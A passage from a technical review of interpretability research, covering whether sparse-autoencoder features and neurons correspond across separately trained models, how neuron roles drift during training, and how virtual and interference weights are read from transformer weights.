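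| Seed 1's SAE on another seed's activations | Without rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | −2.11 to 0.75 | 0.85 to 0.99 |
| Correlation of a feature's activations in the two models | 0.01 to 0.08 | 0.25 to 0.44 |
| Features with a correlation above 0.5 | 0% to 8% | 15% to 51% |

The rotations looked random. Their average distance from the identity, $\lVert R - I\rVert_F$, was 31.99, and the expected distance for a random rotation in 512 dimensions is about $\sqrt{2\cdot 512} = 32$.

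These findings don't fit together neatly. If one stream is a random rotation of the other, a feature should point in unrelated directions in the two models, and the dictionaries should not match until one of them is rotated. Among 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions, the highest cosine with a given direction is about 0.16, so an average cosine of 0.91 before any rotation needs another explanation.

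A likely explanation for the high cosines is that the autoencoders started from the same random weights, though McCann doesn't report whether they did. Each was trained on only 256 sequences of 256 tokens, about 65,000 tokens in all, whereas SAEs are usually trained on hundreds of millions. If the decoder columns started in the same places and hardly moved, they would match across models regardless of what the models had learned. The encoders could still have adapted to each model's own coordinates, which would explain why they failed on the other model. Rotating one dictionary by the fitted $R$ and comparing again would test this. If the columns represent shared features, their similarity should rise from chance to a high value, but if it is left over from the initialisation, it should drop to about 0.16. The high cosines may therefore not be evidence about the models at all, although McCann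 takes them as evidence that decoder geometry is only half of what makes a feature universal.

The restored reconstruction is also weaker evidence than it looks. In a small two-layer model that McCann trained to track nested brackets, the SAE reconstructed random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations, with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98. A good reconstruction after rotation may therefore show little more than an alignment of the directions of greatest variance. The correlations in the second row are better evidence because they compare the two models token by token. They rise clearly after rotation, but 0.25 to 0.44 is far below what we would expect if the models had the same features in different coordinates.

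"Uniformly random" is probably also too strong. Pythia uses LayerNorm, so an exact symmetry of the model must keep the direction of the mean fixed. Models trained with Adam also tend to have a few stream entries with extreme values, and a good map should send one model's outlier entries to the other's. A few such constraints would barely affect a distance summed over 512 dimensions. According to the abstract, the rotation also transfers steering vectors (directions added to the stream to change behaviour). McCann's steering experiments don't test this claim, because they apply the vectors without rotating them. Between Pythia models, all three vectors transferred badly. Between the small bracket models, one of three worked about as well as in its original model, another needed roughly four times the strength, and the third transferred badly.

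The preprint has a single author, an independent researcher, and its largest model has 70 million parameters, so its results need replication before anyone extends them to current models. Its safest finding is that an SAE trained on a model from one seed can't simply be run on a model from another. This undermines the common shortcut of directly comparing SAE directions from separately trained models. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) does this with two text diffusion models, on the grounds that both have the GPT-2 architecture and a residual stream of 768 entries. Equal width makes it possible to compute the cosine between two directions, but the models' axes may still be unrelated.

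### Aligning weights before merging models

Matching units is useful when researchers merge models by averaging their weights, because averaging mismatched units can change the output. In the two-neuron MLP, averaging the original with a copy whose neurons are swapped gives two identical neurons with input weights $(1,-0.5)$ and output weights $(1,2)$. For the input $(1,2)$, the merged MLP returns $(0,0)$, while the original and the copy both return $(2,1)$.

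Zhang and colleagues avoid this by first moving one model as close as possible to the other within its symmetries. For the MLP, they give every possible pair of neurons a score based on their weights,

$$s_{uv} = w_{\text{in},u}\cdot w'_{\text{in},v} + w_{\text{out},u}\cdot w'_{\text{out},v} + b_u b'_v$$

and choose the one-to-one assignment with the highest total. For each attention head they compute the best rotation with the Procrustes formula, using query and key weights in place of activations, and do the same for values and outputs. No text is needed, and matching takes a few seconds.

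The benefit was uneven. The merged models in this comparison are simple averages. The language models are scored by F1, out of 100, and the image model by its percentage of correct answers on CIFAR-10, a set of pictures in ten categories.

| Model and task | Without matching | With matching |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, emotions | 35.87 | 35.87 |
| RoBERTa, names in text | 60.88 | 60.88 |
| RoBERTa, names in unfamiliar datasets | 26.86 | 26.87 |
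| DeBERTa, emotions | 2.99 | 2.99 |
| DeBERTa, names in text | 27.54 | 31.31 |
| DeBERTa, names in unfamiliar datasets | 10.80 | 23.30 |
| Vision transformer, images | 7.60 | 10.22 |

Guessing would get 10% on CIFAR-10, so the model in the last row was useless both before and after matching. With the best merging method tested on images, matching raised accuracy from 32.08% to 32.50%. For a third method, RegMean, the language-model scores without matching are identical to those for simple averaging in all six columns, which suggests a reporting error.

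These experiments provide little evidence about separately trained language models. Zhang and colleagues made each set of language models by fine-tuning one pretrained model on different datasets, and they matched only the attention layers. The models in each set therefore started with the same neuron order and stream coordinates. If two models had unrelated streams, the dot products in $s_{uv}$ would be meaningless unless the streams were also aligned.

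McCann tried a fuller alignment on the two-layer bracket models, searching over head and neuron orders, scales and rotations, including a rotation of the residual stream. The models shared their embedding and unembedding weights. For three of four pairs the outputs were nearly identical, but the best alignment still left a mean squared difference of 0.26 to 0.30 in the worst-matched weight matrix, against a target of 0.001. A better search might reduce this difference somewhat, but the result suggests that these models do the same task with partly different mechanisms, which no change of coordinates could make match.

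### One dictionary for two models

Instead of matching two dictionaries afterwards, one can train a single dictionary on both models. This is the idea of a crosscoder. For the same token it takes the activations $h$ and $h'$ of two models and computes one set of feature activations, from which it rebuilds both:

$$z = \sigma(Uh + U'h' + b), \qquad \hat h = Dz + c, \qquad \hat h' = D'z + c'$$

Feature 4,211 then has a column in $D$ and a column in $D'$, so index 4,211 refers to the same feature in both models. If one column is close to zero, only the other model uses the feature. Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, mention that Lindsey and colleagues used crosscoders in 2024 to find features that a fine-tuned model had but the original model lacked.

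A crosscoder doesn't require the streams to be related by a rotation or even to have the same width. But training the crosscoder partly creates the correspondence it is used to find. If the sparsity rule limits the number of active features, one shared feature uses less of the limit than two separate ones, so training favors pairing features that merely tend to occur together. The result may also depend on the crosscoder's random seed, as with any SAE.

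ITDA avoids learned directions altogether. Its dictionary consists of activations that the model actually produced, each labelled with the prompt and token it came from:

1. Start with the activations of some common tokens.
2. Rebuild each new activation from a few dictionary entries, by repeatedly picking the entry that accounts for most of what is left.
3. If the remaining error exceeds a threshold, add the new activation to the dictionary.

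Each entry is then labeled by a prompt and token, such as "prompt 17, token 9". The same prompt and token exist for every model, so one can compare two dictionaries by counting the labels they share. Leask and colleagues divide this count by the number of labels that occur in either dictionary. The ratio was 0.56 to 0.59 for two GPT-2 models of the same size, and 0.46 to 0.47 for a small and a medium one. If the dictionaries are equal in size, they share about 73% of their entries in the first case and 63% in the second. The difference between the two pairs is modest, and some of the overlap may arise because the procedure goes through the same texts in the same order.

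They also tested whether such scores can match layers, by checking how often a layer is most similar to the layer at the same depth in a model trained from another seed. Random guessing would be right about 8% of the time for GPT-2 small and 4% for GPT-2 medium.

| Score | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 16% | 7% |
| SVCCA, which compares the main directions of variation | 50% | 44% |
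| Linear CKA | 69% | 61% |
| Similarity to a fixed set of example activations | 87% | 78% |
| ITDA, shared labels | 88% | 89% |

The two best methods both describe an activation by its relation to examples. ITDA is also fast, taking about eight minutes per dictionary for GPT-2 small, compared with two to eight hours for an SAE, and Leask and colleagues ran it on the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. But its reconstructions of Gemma 2 were much worse than those of SAEs, and two entries with the same label may not have the same function. One entry for Llama 3.1 70B has the token "a" as its label, but it responds most strongly to offers of help with homework. In another model, the activation for the same token could have different activations near it, and the entry could respond to something else.

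### Inherited neurons and neurons learned twice

Two models can have similar units because both learned them from similar data, or because one model's weights were derived from the other's. Only the first case is evidence that training converges on the same units. In the second case, matching is easy because fine-tuning mostly leaves neurons in place. *One Model to Translate Them All?* (2026) compared how often each MLP neuron was active in translation models fine-tuned separately from one base model. The cosine similarity was typically above 0.98 in the middle and upper layers.

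Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, developed statistical tests for common descent. They call two models independent if their initial weights were drawn separately, even if the training data were the same or one model learned from the other's outputs. The basic test uses the fact that the order of neurons is arbitrary. It matches the neurons of one block with those of the same block in the other model, by the similarity of their reading rows or their activations. If neuron $i$ matches neuron $\pi(i)$ among $h$ neurons, the rank correlation between the two orders is

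$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i (\pi(i)-i)^2}{h(h^2-1)}$$

With four neurons, the matching 1, 2, 4, 3 gives $r = 0.8$, and 3, 1, 4, 2 gives $r = 0$. If the models are independent, every matching order is equally likely, so one can compute the exact probability of getting a given $r$ by chance and combine the results from all blocks.

Zhu and colleagues applied this method to 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture, which form 210 pairs. All 69 related pairs had p-values too small to store in the usual number format. One of these pairs was Llama 2 and Llemma, which has 750 billion tokens of further training. As a control, they trained two 7-billion-parameter OLMo models on the same data from different random seeds. They ran four tests at each of four checkpoints, and one of the 16 p-values was below 0.05, about what chance would produce.

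Similar outputs did not reliably show that one model was derived from another. CodeLlama was fine-tuned from Llama 2, but its predictions differed more from Llama 2's than the first Llama's did, even though the first Llama was trained separately.

Anyone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat the basic test by shuffling its neurons. A second test therefore matches gated neurons twice, once by the sums from the gate row and once by the sums from the other reading row, and measures how well the two matchings agree. If one model is a shuffled copy of the other, both matchings recover the same shuffle. Rotating the stream doesn't hide the origin either, because it leaves both sums unchanged. This test has no exact guarantee, but on 141 independent pairs its values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be. On all related pairs they were close to zero. The test also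 works for single layers, and it showed which layers of Llama 3.1 8B had gone into the smaller Llama 3.2 models.

Zhu and colleagues then replaced one MLP at a time with a randomly initialised one twice as wide, and trained it to give the same outputs as the original. The test still detected the common origin. If the signal comes from the new MLP and not just from the unchanged layers around it, an MLP's function largely determines its neurons, apart from their order. The layers of separately trained models are not trained to compute the same function, which may be why so few of their neurons match.

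The even spread of values for independent pairs is also a rough check on how common universal neurons are. A block of Llama 2 7B has 11,008 neurons. If 1% of them had a true counterpart in the same block of another model, the two matchings would agree on these, and $r$ would be about 0.01. Chance alone could produce a value that large in one block, but the effect should be noticeable over 32 blocks. So the share in these models is probably below 1%, unless the test's matching misses many true pairs. Gurnee and colleagues found 1% to 4%, but they allowed matches in any block and compared models trained on the same data, so the two results don't conflict. The result here suggests that their range is near the upper end of what to expect when the training data differ as well.

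## Does a unit keep its role as training continues?

Neuron 305 of layer 12 has the same address in any two checkpoints of one training run, so there is no need to match neurons between them. But the neuron's weights have changed, and its role may have changed too. Similarly, individual neurons in animals gradually change how they respond to the same stimulus while the animal's behaviour stays the same, according to the review *Learning continually with representational drift* (2025). Neuroscientists call this representational drift. The information in a large population of neurons often remains comparatively stable.

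### Which neurons respond to a Python construct

Wilam (2026), in *Representational drift in a code model*, looked for the same effect in OpenCoder-1.5B, a small language model for code. The preprint follows 169 Python constructs, such as the keyword `for`, the built-in function `len` and the list comprehension, through 35 checkpoints between 4 billion and 2 trillion training tokens. At each checkpoint, Wilam finds a construct's "carriers" as follows:

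1. Take 720 prompts that contain the construct in its role, and 720 that contain the same token elsewhere, for instance `for` inside a comment.
2. Record all 147,456 MLP neurons at the construct's first token, and express each activation in units of that neuron's usual spread on ordinary code.
3. For every neuron, subtract the average over the second set of prompts from the average over the first.
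4. Keep the 5% of neurons with the largest differences, which makes 7,373 carriers.

The choice of prompts affects which neurons make the top 5%, so Wilam drew the whole prompt collection twice. The two versions use the same eight code patterns per construct but put them in different surroundings. At a trained checkpoint, their carrier sets overlap by about 84%, compared with 5% for two random sets, so the noise level is about 16%. Varying the code patterns too would probably have raised it.

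The table shows the share of carriers that had left the set by a later checkpoint, after subtracting the noise level.

| Steps between checkpoints | Earlier reading | Later reading |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 54%, at 4 billion tokens | 19%, near 84 billion tokens |
| 20,000–30,000 | 40%, at 84 billion tokens | 30%, near the end |
| 50,000–100,000 | 53%, at 84 billion tokens | 35%, near the end |

The change slows but doesn't stop. Near the end of training, almost half the set is still replaced over 20,000 to 30,000 steps, including changes due to noise. Wilam had predicted beforehand that most of the 169 constructs would settle at some point, but found no such point for any of them.

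After seeing the data, Wilam had to repair the rule for detecting when a construct settles. An early version dated twelve constructs to the same checkpoint near the end of training, only because the last checkpoints have closer neighbours to compare with. To test the repaired rule, Wilam inserted artificial settlings into the measured curves. The rule found over 99% of the abrupt ones, and over 99% of the gradual ones up to 500 billion tokens. It missed every gradual one at 1 trillion tokens or later, so constructs may still settle gradually late in training without being detected.

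### What happens when the carriers are removed

For 16 of the constructs, Python's grammar constrains what comes next at certain positions, as with the colon after `for x in y`. The loss at these positions mostly stopped falling within the first 4% of training. From 84 billion tokens to the end, it was flat in 20 of 24 measured series and rose in the other four.

Wilam then removed each construct's current carriers and compared the damage with that from removing random sets of the same size. The median extra loss was 0.06 nats at 4 billion tokens, 0.25 at 84 billion and 0.40 at the end. (A nat is the usual unit of loss, and an extra 0.40 nats lowers the probability of the correct token by about a third.) The 95% intervals for the last two values, 0.03 to 0.66 and 0.10 to 0.70, overlap almost completely. The evidence that the model relies on its carriers is therefore stronger than the evidence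 that this reliance kept growing after 84 billion tokens.

Only 14% of the carriers found at 84 billion tokens were still in the set at the end of training. Wilam found that removing this old set from the final model did 0.14 nats more damage than removing random neurons, but the interval ran from −0.01 to 0.42, so the old set wasn't clearly distinguishable from a random one. The old carriers may still matter, because the comparison covers only 14 constructs and the old set did more damage than random neurons in ten of them. The evidence is clearer that removing the old set does less damage than removing the current one, by a median of 0.28 nats.

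Carriers that leave a construct's set often return to it. Of 18 million departures between neighbouring checkpoints, 57% ended in a return, compared with 17% for control neurons that were outside the set at the same time. The median absence was 10,000 steps. But the set as a whole never returned to an earlier state. Wilam describes this as a lasting pool of suitable neurons from which training keeps drawing a different sample.

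The comparison with 17% probably overstates how unusual these neurons are. A third of departing neurons still rank between the top 5% and the top 10%, so they are closer to the cutoff than a typical neuron outside the set. But most departures are real changes, because 92.5% of them involve a drop larger than the difference between the two collections of prompts.

Being a carrier is also a fairly weak role. Each of the 169 sets contains 5% of the neurons, so the average neuron belongs to more than eight sets. A neuron that leaves the set for `for` loops is no longer among the 7,373 that respond most to them, but it probably never responded only to loops. Stricter sets of the top 1% changed at nearly the same rate, so the 5% cut-off doesn't explain the changes. The larger uncertainty is that all these results come from one training run of one model, with artificial Python prompts.

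### Units that stay put

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) examines a single skill, subject-verb agreement, in Pythia models. The tests use pairs of sentence openings, such as "The key to the cabinet" and "The keys to the cabinet", and the model has to prefer "is" after the first and "are" after the second. Ten Pythia models of 410 million parameters learned the skill early, reaching a median accuracy of 96.9% by step 2,000 of 143,000. Median accuracy at the end of training was 91.7%.

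At each checkpoint, researchers looked for the smallest set of top-ranked neurons at the subject that accounted for at least half of the agreement effect. They tested this by replacing the neurons' activations with averages and by swapping in activations from the other sentence of the pair. In the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, the set had 42 neurons at step 8,000 and 21 at step 18,000. All 21 were among the original 42, and 18 of them were still in the set at the end of training. Across the ten smaller models, the neurons present in every set after step 8,000 made up a median of 85% of each model's smallest set.

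The attention heads were less stable. In the larger model, two heads carried the subject's number to the verb early in training, and a third head did so later. Many of the same neurons remained relevant but acted through the new head. A label such as "responds to plural subjects" would still have fit those neurons, even though a circuit diagram from the early checkpoint would have shown the wrong head. Wilam cites a related finding by Aljaafari and colleagues that, in circuits for semantic roles, the main nodes settled early but their connection strengths kept changing.

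Nandan and colleagues measured how often universal neurons in GPT-2 small stay universal during training. A neuron is universal if its activations correlate strongly with those of a neuron in a separately trained model. Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at 100,000 steps were still universal at 300,000, and over 90% in the last two layers. Layers 3 to 5 were less stable. A neuron could change its role and still count as universal if it had a close match at both times, though that can't be common. Universal neurons are also a small minority, presumably the ones that the training data determine most firmly.

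Fine-tuning seems to disturb neurons less than pretraining does. Davies projected the reading rows of Llama 3.1 8B and its instruction-tuned version onto the vocabulary and found that 75.4% of neurons, including the "dog" neuron, had the same top token in both. With a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, that can't be chance. Where the top token changed, the row may have moved only slightly, since two tokens with nearly equal scores can swap places. But the comparison covers only the direction of one row of weights per neuron, which doesn't establish whether the neuron kept its role. Even a neuron with no clear role has a top token, and a row that hasn't moved can produce different activations if its input from earlier layers has changed.

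In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied units whose removal disables a model. They added noise to the input, ranked units by how much their activations changed, and removed them from the top down until perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) had risen at least tenfold. In 21 models, this took between 3 and 45 units. They found three such units in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-72B and seven in the instruction-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, and then removed the units at the same addresses in related models.

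| Model | Units removed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, base | 3 | 5.50 | 51,351 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, instruction-tuned | 3 | 6.48 | 22,315 |
| Llama 3 70B, base | 7 | 4.35 | 33 million |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 7 | 4.25 | 21 million |
| Llama 3.3 70B, instruction-tuned | 7 | 5.54 | 3.9 million |

This is strong evidence that fine-tuning leaves essential units in the same positions. It's less clear that these units are neurons in the sense used here. Qin and colleagues locate most of them in the matrix that writes to the stream, and count them separately from units in the two reading matrices. Those units are therefore probably entries of the vector that the MLP adds to the stream, perhaps related to the outlier entries that the Adam optimiser produces. The critical units also share their role. In the one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, removing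 all four raised perplexity from 18 to 1.6 million, but removing any three raised it to 25 at most.

### Reorganisation inside the experts

Mixture-of-experts models add a level at which a role could be stable, because a whole expert might keep its importance while the neurons inside it change. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, measure a neuron's importance by the size of what it writes to the stream, including the weight that the router gives its expert:

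$$I = \Big(\sum_t \big(p(t)\,n(t)\big)^2\Big)^{1/2}\,\lVert w_{\text{out}}\rVert$$

Here $p(t)$ is the router's weight at token $t$, $n(t)$ is the neuron's activation and $w_{\text{out}}$ is the neuron's writing column. They ranked all the neurons in a layer by $I$, ranked the experts by the sum of $I$ over each expert's neurons, and correlated the rankings between checkpoints.

| Median rank correlation | OLMoE | OpenMoE |
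|---|---|---|
| Experts, neighbouring pretraining checkpoints | 0.990 | 0.916 |
| Neurons, neighbouring pretraining checkpoints | 0.939 | 0.842 |
| Neurons, first and last pretraining checkpoint | 0.337 | 0.450 |

Changes in routing don't explain all of this. Zhou and colleagues selected cases where the neuron ranking changed noticeably between checkpoints even though at most 5% of the routing load moved. When they measured again on other text, 209 of the 240 cases in OLMoE and 22 of the 27 in OpenMoE still met both criteria.

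Training after pretraining changed the rankings much less, with median correlations above 0.99. Most of the change came in supervised fine-tuning, the first stage in turning a base model into an assistant. The neuron correlation across that stage was 0.97 for OLMoE but only 0.85 for Instella, another open mixture-of-experts model. Later stages, such as preference optimisation, barely changed the rankings.

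Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Deconstructing Pre-training*, report results for single neurons in OLMoE that are compatible with those of Zhou and colleagues. They ranked each neuron by how much its output raised the probability of the correct answer on 906 facts, and compared the top 1% at successive checkpoints. The overlap (shared neurons divided by those in either set) rose to 44.2% by the end, so even the most stable pair of sets had only about 61% of their neurons in common. The paper also describes OLMoE as having a stable importance profile before step 100,000, but that description concerns whole layers.

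The dense OLMo-7B changed far more. Its overlap never exceeded 10.2% and was 4.9% at the end, compared with roughly 0.5% for random sets. Wang and colleagues did not repeat the measurement, so we can't tell how much of this is noise. Their checkpoints also seem to be farther apart later in training, which would reduce the overlap even if the speed of change stayed the same. The low values probably reflect real turnover, but we can't estimate its rate from them.

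### How far the results conflict

Side by side, the studies range from almost complete replacement to almost complete persistence, but each defines a neuron's role in its own way.

| Study | What defines the role | Points compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilam | strength of response to a construct | 84 billion and 2 trillion tokens | 14% of carriers still in the set |
| Wang and colleagues | effect on the probability of facts | successive checkpoints of OLMo-7B | overlap of 10.2% at most |
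| Zhou and colleagues | size of the contribution to the stream | first and last OLMoE checkpoint | rank correlation of 0.337 |
| Yao and colleagues | causal effect on verb agreement | step 18,000 and the end | 18 of 21 neurons kept |
| Nandan and colleagues | recurrence in another model | 100,000 and 300,000 steps | over 80% still universal |
| Davies | direction of a reading row | before and after instruction tuning | same top token for 75.4% |
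| Qin and colleagues | collapse when a set is removed | base and fine-tuned variants | same set disables both |

The definitions cover very different numbers of units, which explains much of the disagreement. The 21 agreement neurons are 0.016% of the neurons in their model, while a carrier set is 5%. A small core with a large effect could persist inside a large set whose other members change. Wilam's data contain a weak hint of this, since neurons with large responses kept their relative order slightly better than those with small ones. But the smallest sets in that analysis had 744 neurons, so nobody has yet shown that Python constructs have such a core.

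The statistics also differ, and the same data can look almost perfectly stable by rank correlation but much less stable by a count of which units stay in the top set. If the scores followed a bell curve, roughly a quarter of the top 5% would change between the two checkpoints even with a rank correlation of 0.94.

The amount of training between the compared models also matters. Davies and Qin and colleagues compare a base model with its fine-tuned version, usually a short period of training, while Wilam's comparison spans nearly all of pretraining. These results would conflict only if neurons changed roles as fast in fine-tuning as in pretraining, and the correlations reported by Zhou and colleagues suggest that they mostly don't.

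Two studies still disagree about whether neurons keep their roles in skills that a model learned early and never lost. The neurons that matter for verb agreement in Pythia largely do, but those that respond to Python constructs in OpenCoder don't. The studies differ in method, language and model, and also in learning rate, which fell during Pythia's training but stayed constant during OpenCoder's. Repeating each method on the other model would narrow down the cause.

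### Movement that leaves the loss unchanged

The usual explanation for drift is that many settings of the weights do a job equally well, and the noise of training keeps pushing the model from one to another. Suppose that neurons A and B both read the same feature $f$, which is never negative, and write the same vector. A reads it with weight $a$ and B with weight $b$, neither of them negative. Together they write that vector with strength

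$$\operatorname{ReLU}(a f) + \operatorname{ReLU}(b f) = (a+b)\,f$$

The output stays the same as long as $a+b=1$, and the loss does not prevent the pair from drifting from $(0.9,\,0.1)$ to $(0.1,\,0.9)$. Removing A reduces the output by 90% at the start but only 10% at the end, much as Wilam's old carriers matter less in the final model.

The exact symmetries of a transformer can't account for the drift. Most of them leave neuron activations unchanged, and rescaling a neuron has no effect once Wilam divides by that neuron's usual spread. Reordering neurons would change the set, but training moves in small steps and can't simply swap two neurons. The drift therefore requires redundancy like that of A and B, which depends on what this particular model has learned.

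Wilam tests a version of the idea that Pashakhanloo and Koulakov derived in 2023 for a two-layer network, in which random gradient noise moves the weights along directions that don't affect the loss. The drift should then continue at a steady speed while the learning rate is constant, and be slower for inputs that occur often. Neither prediction held in OpenCoder, where the change kept slowing at a constant learning rate and the carriers of common constructs changed about as fast as those of rare ones.

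The weights moved less far than independent random steps would have carried them. OpenCoder's release doesn't name its optimiser, but if it was one like Adam, each step changed each weight by about the learning rate $\eta$. If successive steps were independent, $D$ steps would move a weight by about $\eta\sqrt{D}$. With $\eta = 0.0003$, that is 0.047 after 25,000 steps. In layer 12, the only layer Wilam measured, the weights covered about 65% of this distance early in training and 30% late. The steps increasingly cancelled one another, as if the weights were confined to a shrinking region. The weight matrices also grew by 81% to 89%, and a step of a given size turns a longer row by a smaller angle. That may account for part of the slowdown in turnover, but not for the shorter distances.

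Wilam concludes that gradient noise most likely moves the carriers among equivalent implementations. The returning neurons and the flat loss fit this well, but the evidence is circumstantial, and some of the drift has a direction. The keyword `for` is one token when indented and another at the start of a line. The overlap between the two tokens' carriers rose from 44% to 59% of the maximum that the noise allows, so the response was moving from the token towards its grammatical role. Newly learned material might also push carriers out, but this explanation has little support. If neurons were being competed for, those that belong to the most sets should have changed most, but they changed least.

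Studies of other networks support the general mechanism. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analyses deep linear networks, which have no nonlinear function between their matrices, and shows that their hidden activations can change while the network computes exactly the same function. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (2026) trained image classifiers on a sequence of tasks. A rule that only preserved the network's outputs on old tasks allowed moderate drift. A strong penalty on changing the weights important for old tasks nearly stopped the drift, but the network then learned later tasks less well. Some drift may therefore be necessary for learning anything new, at least in these networks.

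When OpenCoder's developers lowered the learning rate in a final phase, the turnover slowed for all 169 constructs. They also changed the mix of training data at the same time, so it's unclear whether the lower learning rate caused the slowdown. To isolate its effect, Wilam proposes training one model twice on the same data, once with a constant learning rate and once with a falling one.

### Reusing a label or a probe after an update

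Whether an old neuron label can still be trusted depends on how the model was updated. After fine-tuning, a reasonable first guess is that the label still holds, and comparing the neuron's reading row between the two weight files takes seconds. This guess is least reliable when the fine-tuning turns a base model into an assistant. After long further pretraining, an old label is little more than a hint about where to look, except perhaps for the few neurons with a large causal effect.

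Checking a label means running the same labelled prompts through both models, ideally in two versions with different surrounding text. Without the second version, a noise level like Wilam's 16% would look like change. It also helps to compare how neurons rank, not just the size of their activations. In OpenCoder, the raw response shrank over training for 148 of the 169 constructs, so an alarm that goes off above a fixed activation value could stop going off even though the neuron still responds to the same thing.

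A probe that combines many activations can stay accurate after changes that make a single-neuron label wrong. In the example with A and B, the output of a probe that reads only A falls from $0.9f$ to $0.1f$, while the output of one that adds both neurons stays at $f$. A combined probe stays accurate only if its weights happen to match what the drift preserves. In the deep linear networks, the best linear decoder for the initial activations soon became inaccurate as the weights drifted, although the network's outputs never changed. Unchanged behaviour after an update therefore doesn't show that an old probe still works.

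Refitting the probe is usually easy, but it doesn't show whether the old probe still works. Linear probes in OpenCoder recognised constructs with a median accuracy of at least 99.8% at each of the three trained checkpoints where Wilam ran them. The information was therefore available at all three, but a probe fitted at one checkpoint might not have worked at the next. Testing this requires running the old probe, with its old threshold, on labelled activations from the new model before fitting a new one.

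## How much do the weights alone reveal about what will be active?

Checking an old label or probe requires new activations from labelled text. A check based on the weights would also cover texts nobody thought to test, and the weights alone were enough for the Polish-surname feature of Dunefsky and colleagues. Whether they are enough in general depends on how often a model's strongest connections are also the ones it uses.

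### Reading a connection from the weights

As with transcoders, the direct connection between two features at one token is the dot product of the direction $d_i$ that feature $i$ writes and the direction $e_j$ that a later feature $j$ reads:

$$V_{ij} = e_j\cdot d_i$$

Researchers call this a virtual weight, because no single entry of the weight file contains it. On each text, the activation $z_i$ scales it, as does any normalisation in between. If an attention head carries the information over from another token, the head's value and output matrices come between the two directions:

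$$V^{\text{head}}_{ij} = e_j\cdot(W_O W_V\, d_i)$$

A longer route adds more matrices to the chain.

Few of these products will be zero. With 16,384 features in each of two layers and a stream of 768 entries, the writing and reading directions consist of about 25 million numbers, but they determine 268 million connections. Training can't set each connection separately, so the useful ones come with many accidental ones.

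An accidental connection can be strong and still have no effect. In a small example, the stream has two entries. An early feature for French words writes $(1, 0)$, and an early feature for Arabic letters writes $(1.5,\,2)$. A later feature reads along $(1, 0)$, subtracts a threshold of 2 and sets negative results to zero.

| Token | French feature | Arabic feature | Later feature |
|---|---|---|---|
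| French word | 3 | 0 | $3-2=1$ |
| Arabic letter | 0 | 1 | $1.5-2<0$, so 0 |
| Both at once | 3 | 1 | $3+1.5-2=2.5$ |

The virtual weight from the Arabic feature is 1.5 and the one from the French feature is 1, but the Arabic feature never changes the later feature's activation. It never reaches the threshold alone, and the two early features never occur at the same token. Someone who ranked the connections by weight would therefore wrongly conclude that the later feature responds mainly to Arabic. Removing the Arabic connection would not reduce the training loss, so it can remain after training, and it could still take effect on an unusual text in which both features were active at once.

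### Interference in a trained model

Connections like these, which are irrelevant or harmful to what the model does, are called interference weights. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for them in a trained transformer with one layer, 2.9 million weights and no normalisation. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder and multiplied out all 331 million connections among input tokens, positions, features and output tokens.

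The largest direct connection from the input token "IN" favours "utions" as the next token. "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data, so the connection can only make predictions on that data worse. The model can still complete ACETYLCHOLINE because other paths favour the final "E" strongly enough to outweigh this connection.

To tell such connections apart from useful ones, Turner and colleagues estimate how much each one changes the model's output probabilities. For a connection of strength $w$ from a source with activation $z$ to an output token with probability $p$, the estimate is

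$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac12\, w^2\;\mathbb{E}\big[z^2\,p\,(1-p)\big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the tokens of a large body of text. A strong connection scores low if its source is rarely active, or if the output token is never plausible when the source is active. The connection to "utions" scores about a thousand times lower than the most effective connections from "IN". A second measure, helpfulness, is the average rise in loss when one removes the connection.

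Helpful and harmful connections occurred at every strength, so strength did not reliably indicate whether a connection was helpful. One feature responds to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its strongest output connections lead to Arabic-script tokens. Another feature responds to Chinese text, and its strongest connections lead, as expected, to the first bytes of Chinese characters.

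A third feature shows how a list of strong connections can mislead even when the connections have real effects. This feature is active almost only on line breaks in blocks of code. Attention to earlier code activates it, and strongly negative connections from spaces block this input on spaces but not on line breaks. The connection from the line-break token itself is weak. The strongest positive connections come from positions in the text, which makes the feature appear to track position, but the position inputs that arrive directly nearly cancel those that arrive through attention.

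Removing the least effective 70% of connections raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. These cuts still leave 50 million to 100 million connections for a model with 2.9 million weights. Nearly half of a random sample had positive average helpfulness, although most of the total benefit came from a few per cent of them. So even a perfect filter would still leave a long list to read. Turner and colleagues suspect that they need a better set of units rather than a better filter. They expect similar interference between the units of parameter decomposition, a family of methods that split each weight matrix into a sum of simpler matrices.

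It is unclear how common harmful connections are in large models. The tiny model was trained for one pass over about 98 million tokens, and its loss was still falling when training stopped, so longer training might have removed some of its harmful connections.

### Weighting connections by joint activity

A cheaper remedy comes from the work on circuit tracing that Anthropic published in 2025. It multiplies each virtual weight by a measure of how often, and how strongly, the two features are active together. There are two versions, and Dunefsky and colleagues had already used the first:

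$$V^{\text{ERA}}_{ij} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(z_j>0)\,z_i\big]\,V_{ij}, \qquad V^{\text{TWERA}}_{ij} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[z_j z_i]}{\mathbb{E}[z_j]}\,V_{ij}$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}(z_j>0)$ is 1 when feature $j$ is active and 0 otherwise. ERA (expected residual attribution) is the average amount that $i$ contributes to $j$ through the direct connection, counting only tokens where $j$ is active. TWERA, the target-weighted version, gives more weight to tokens where $j$ is strongly active, because weak activations often have unrelated causes.

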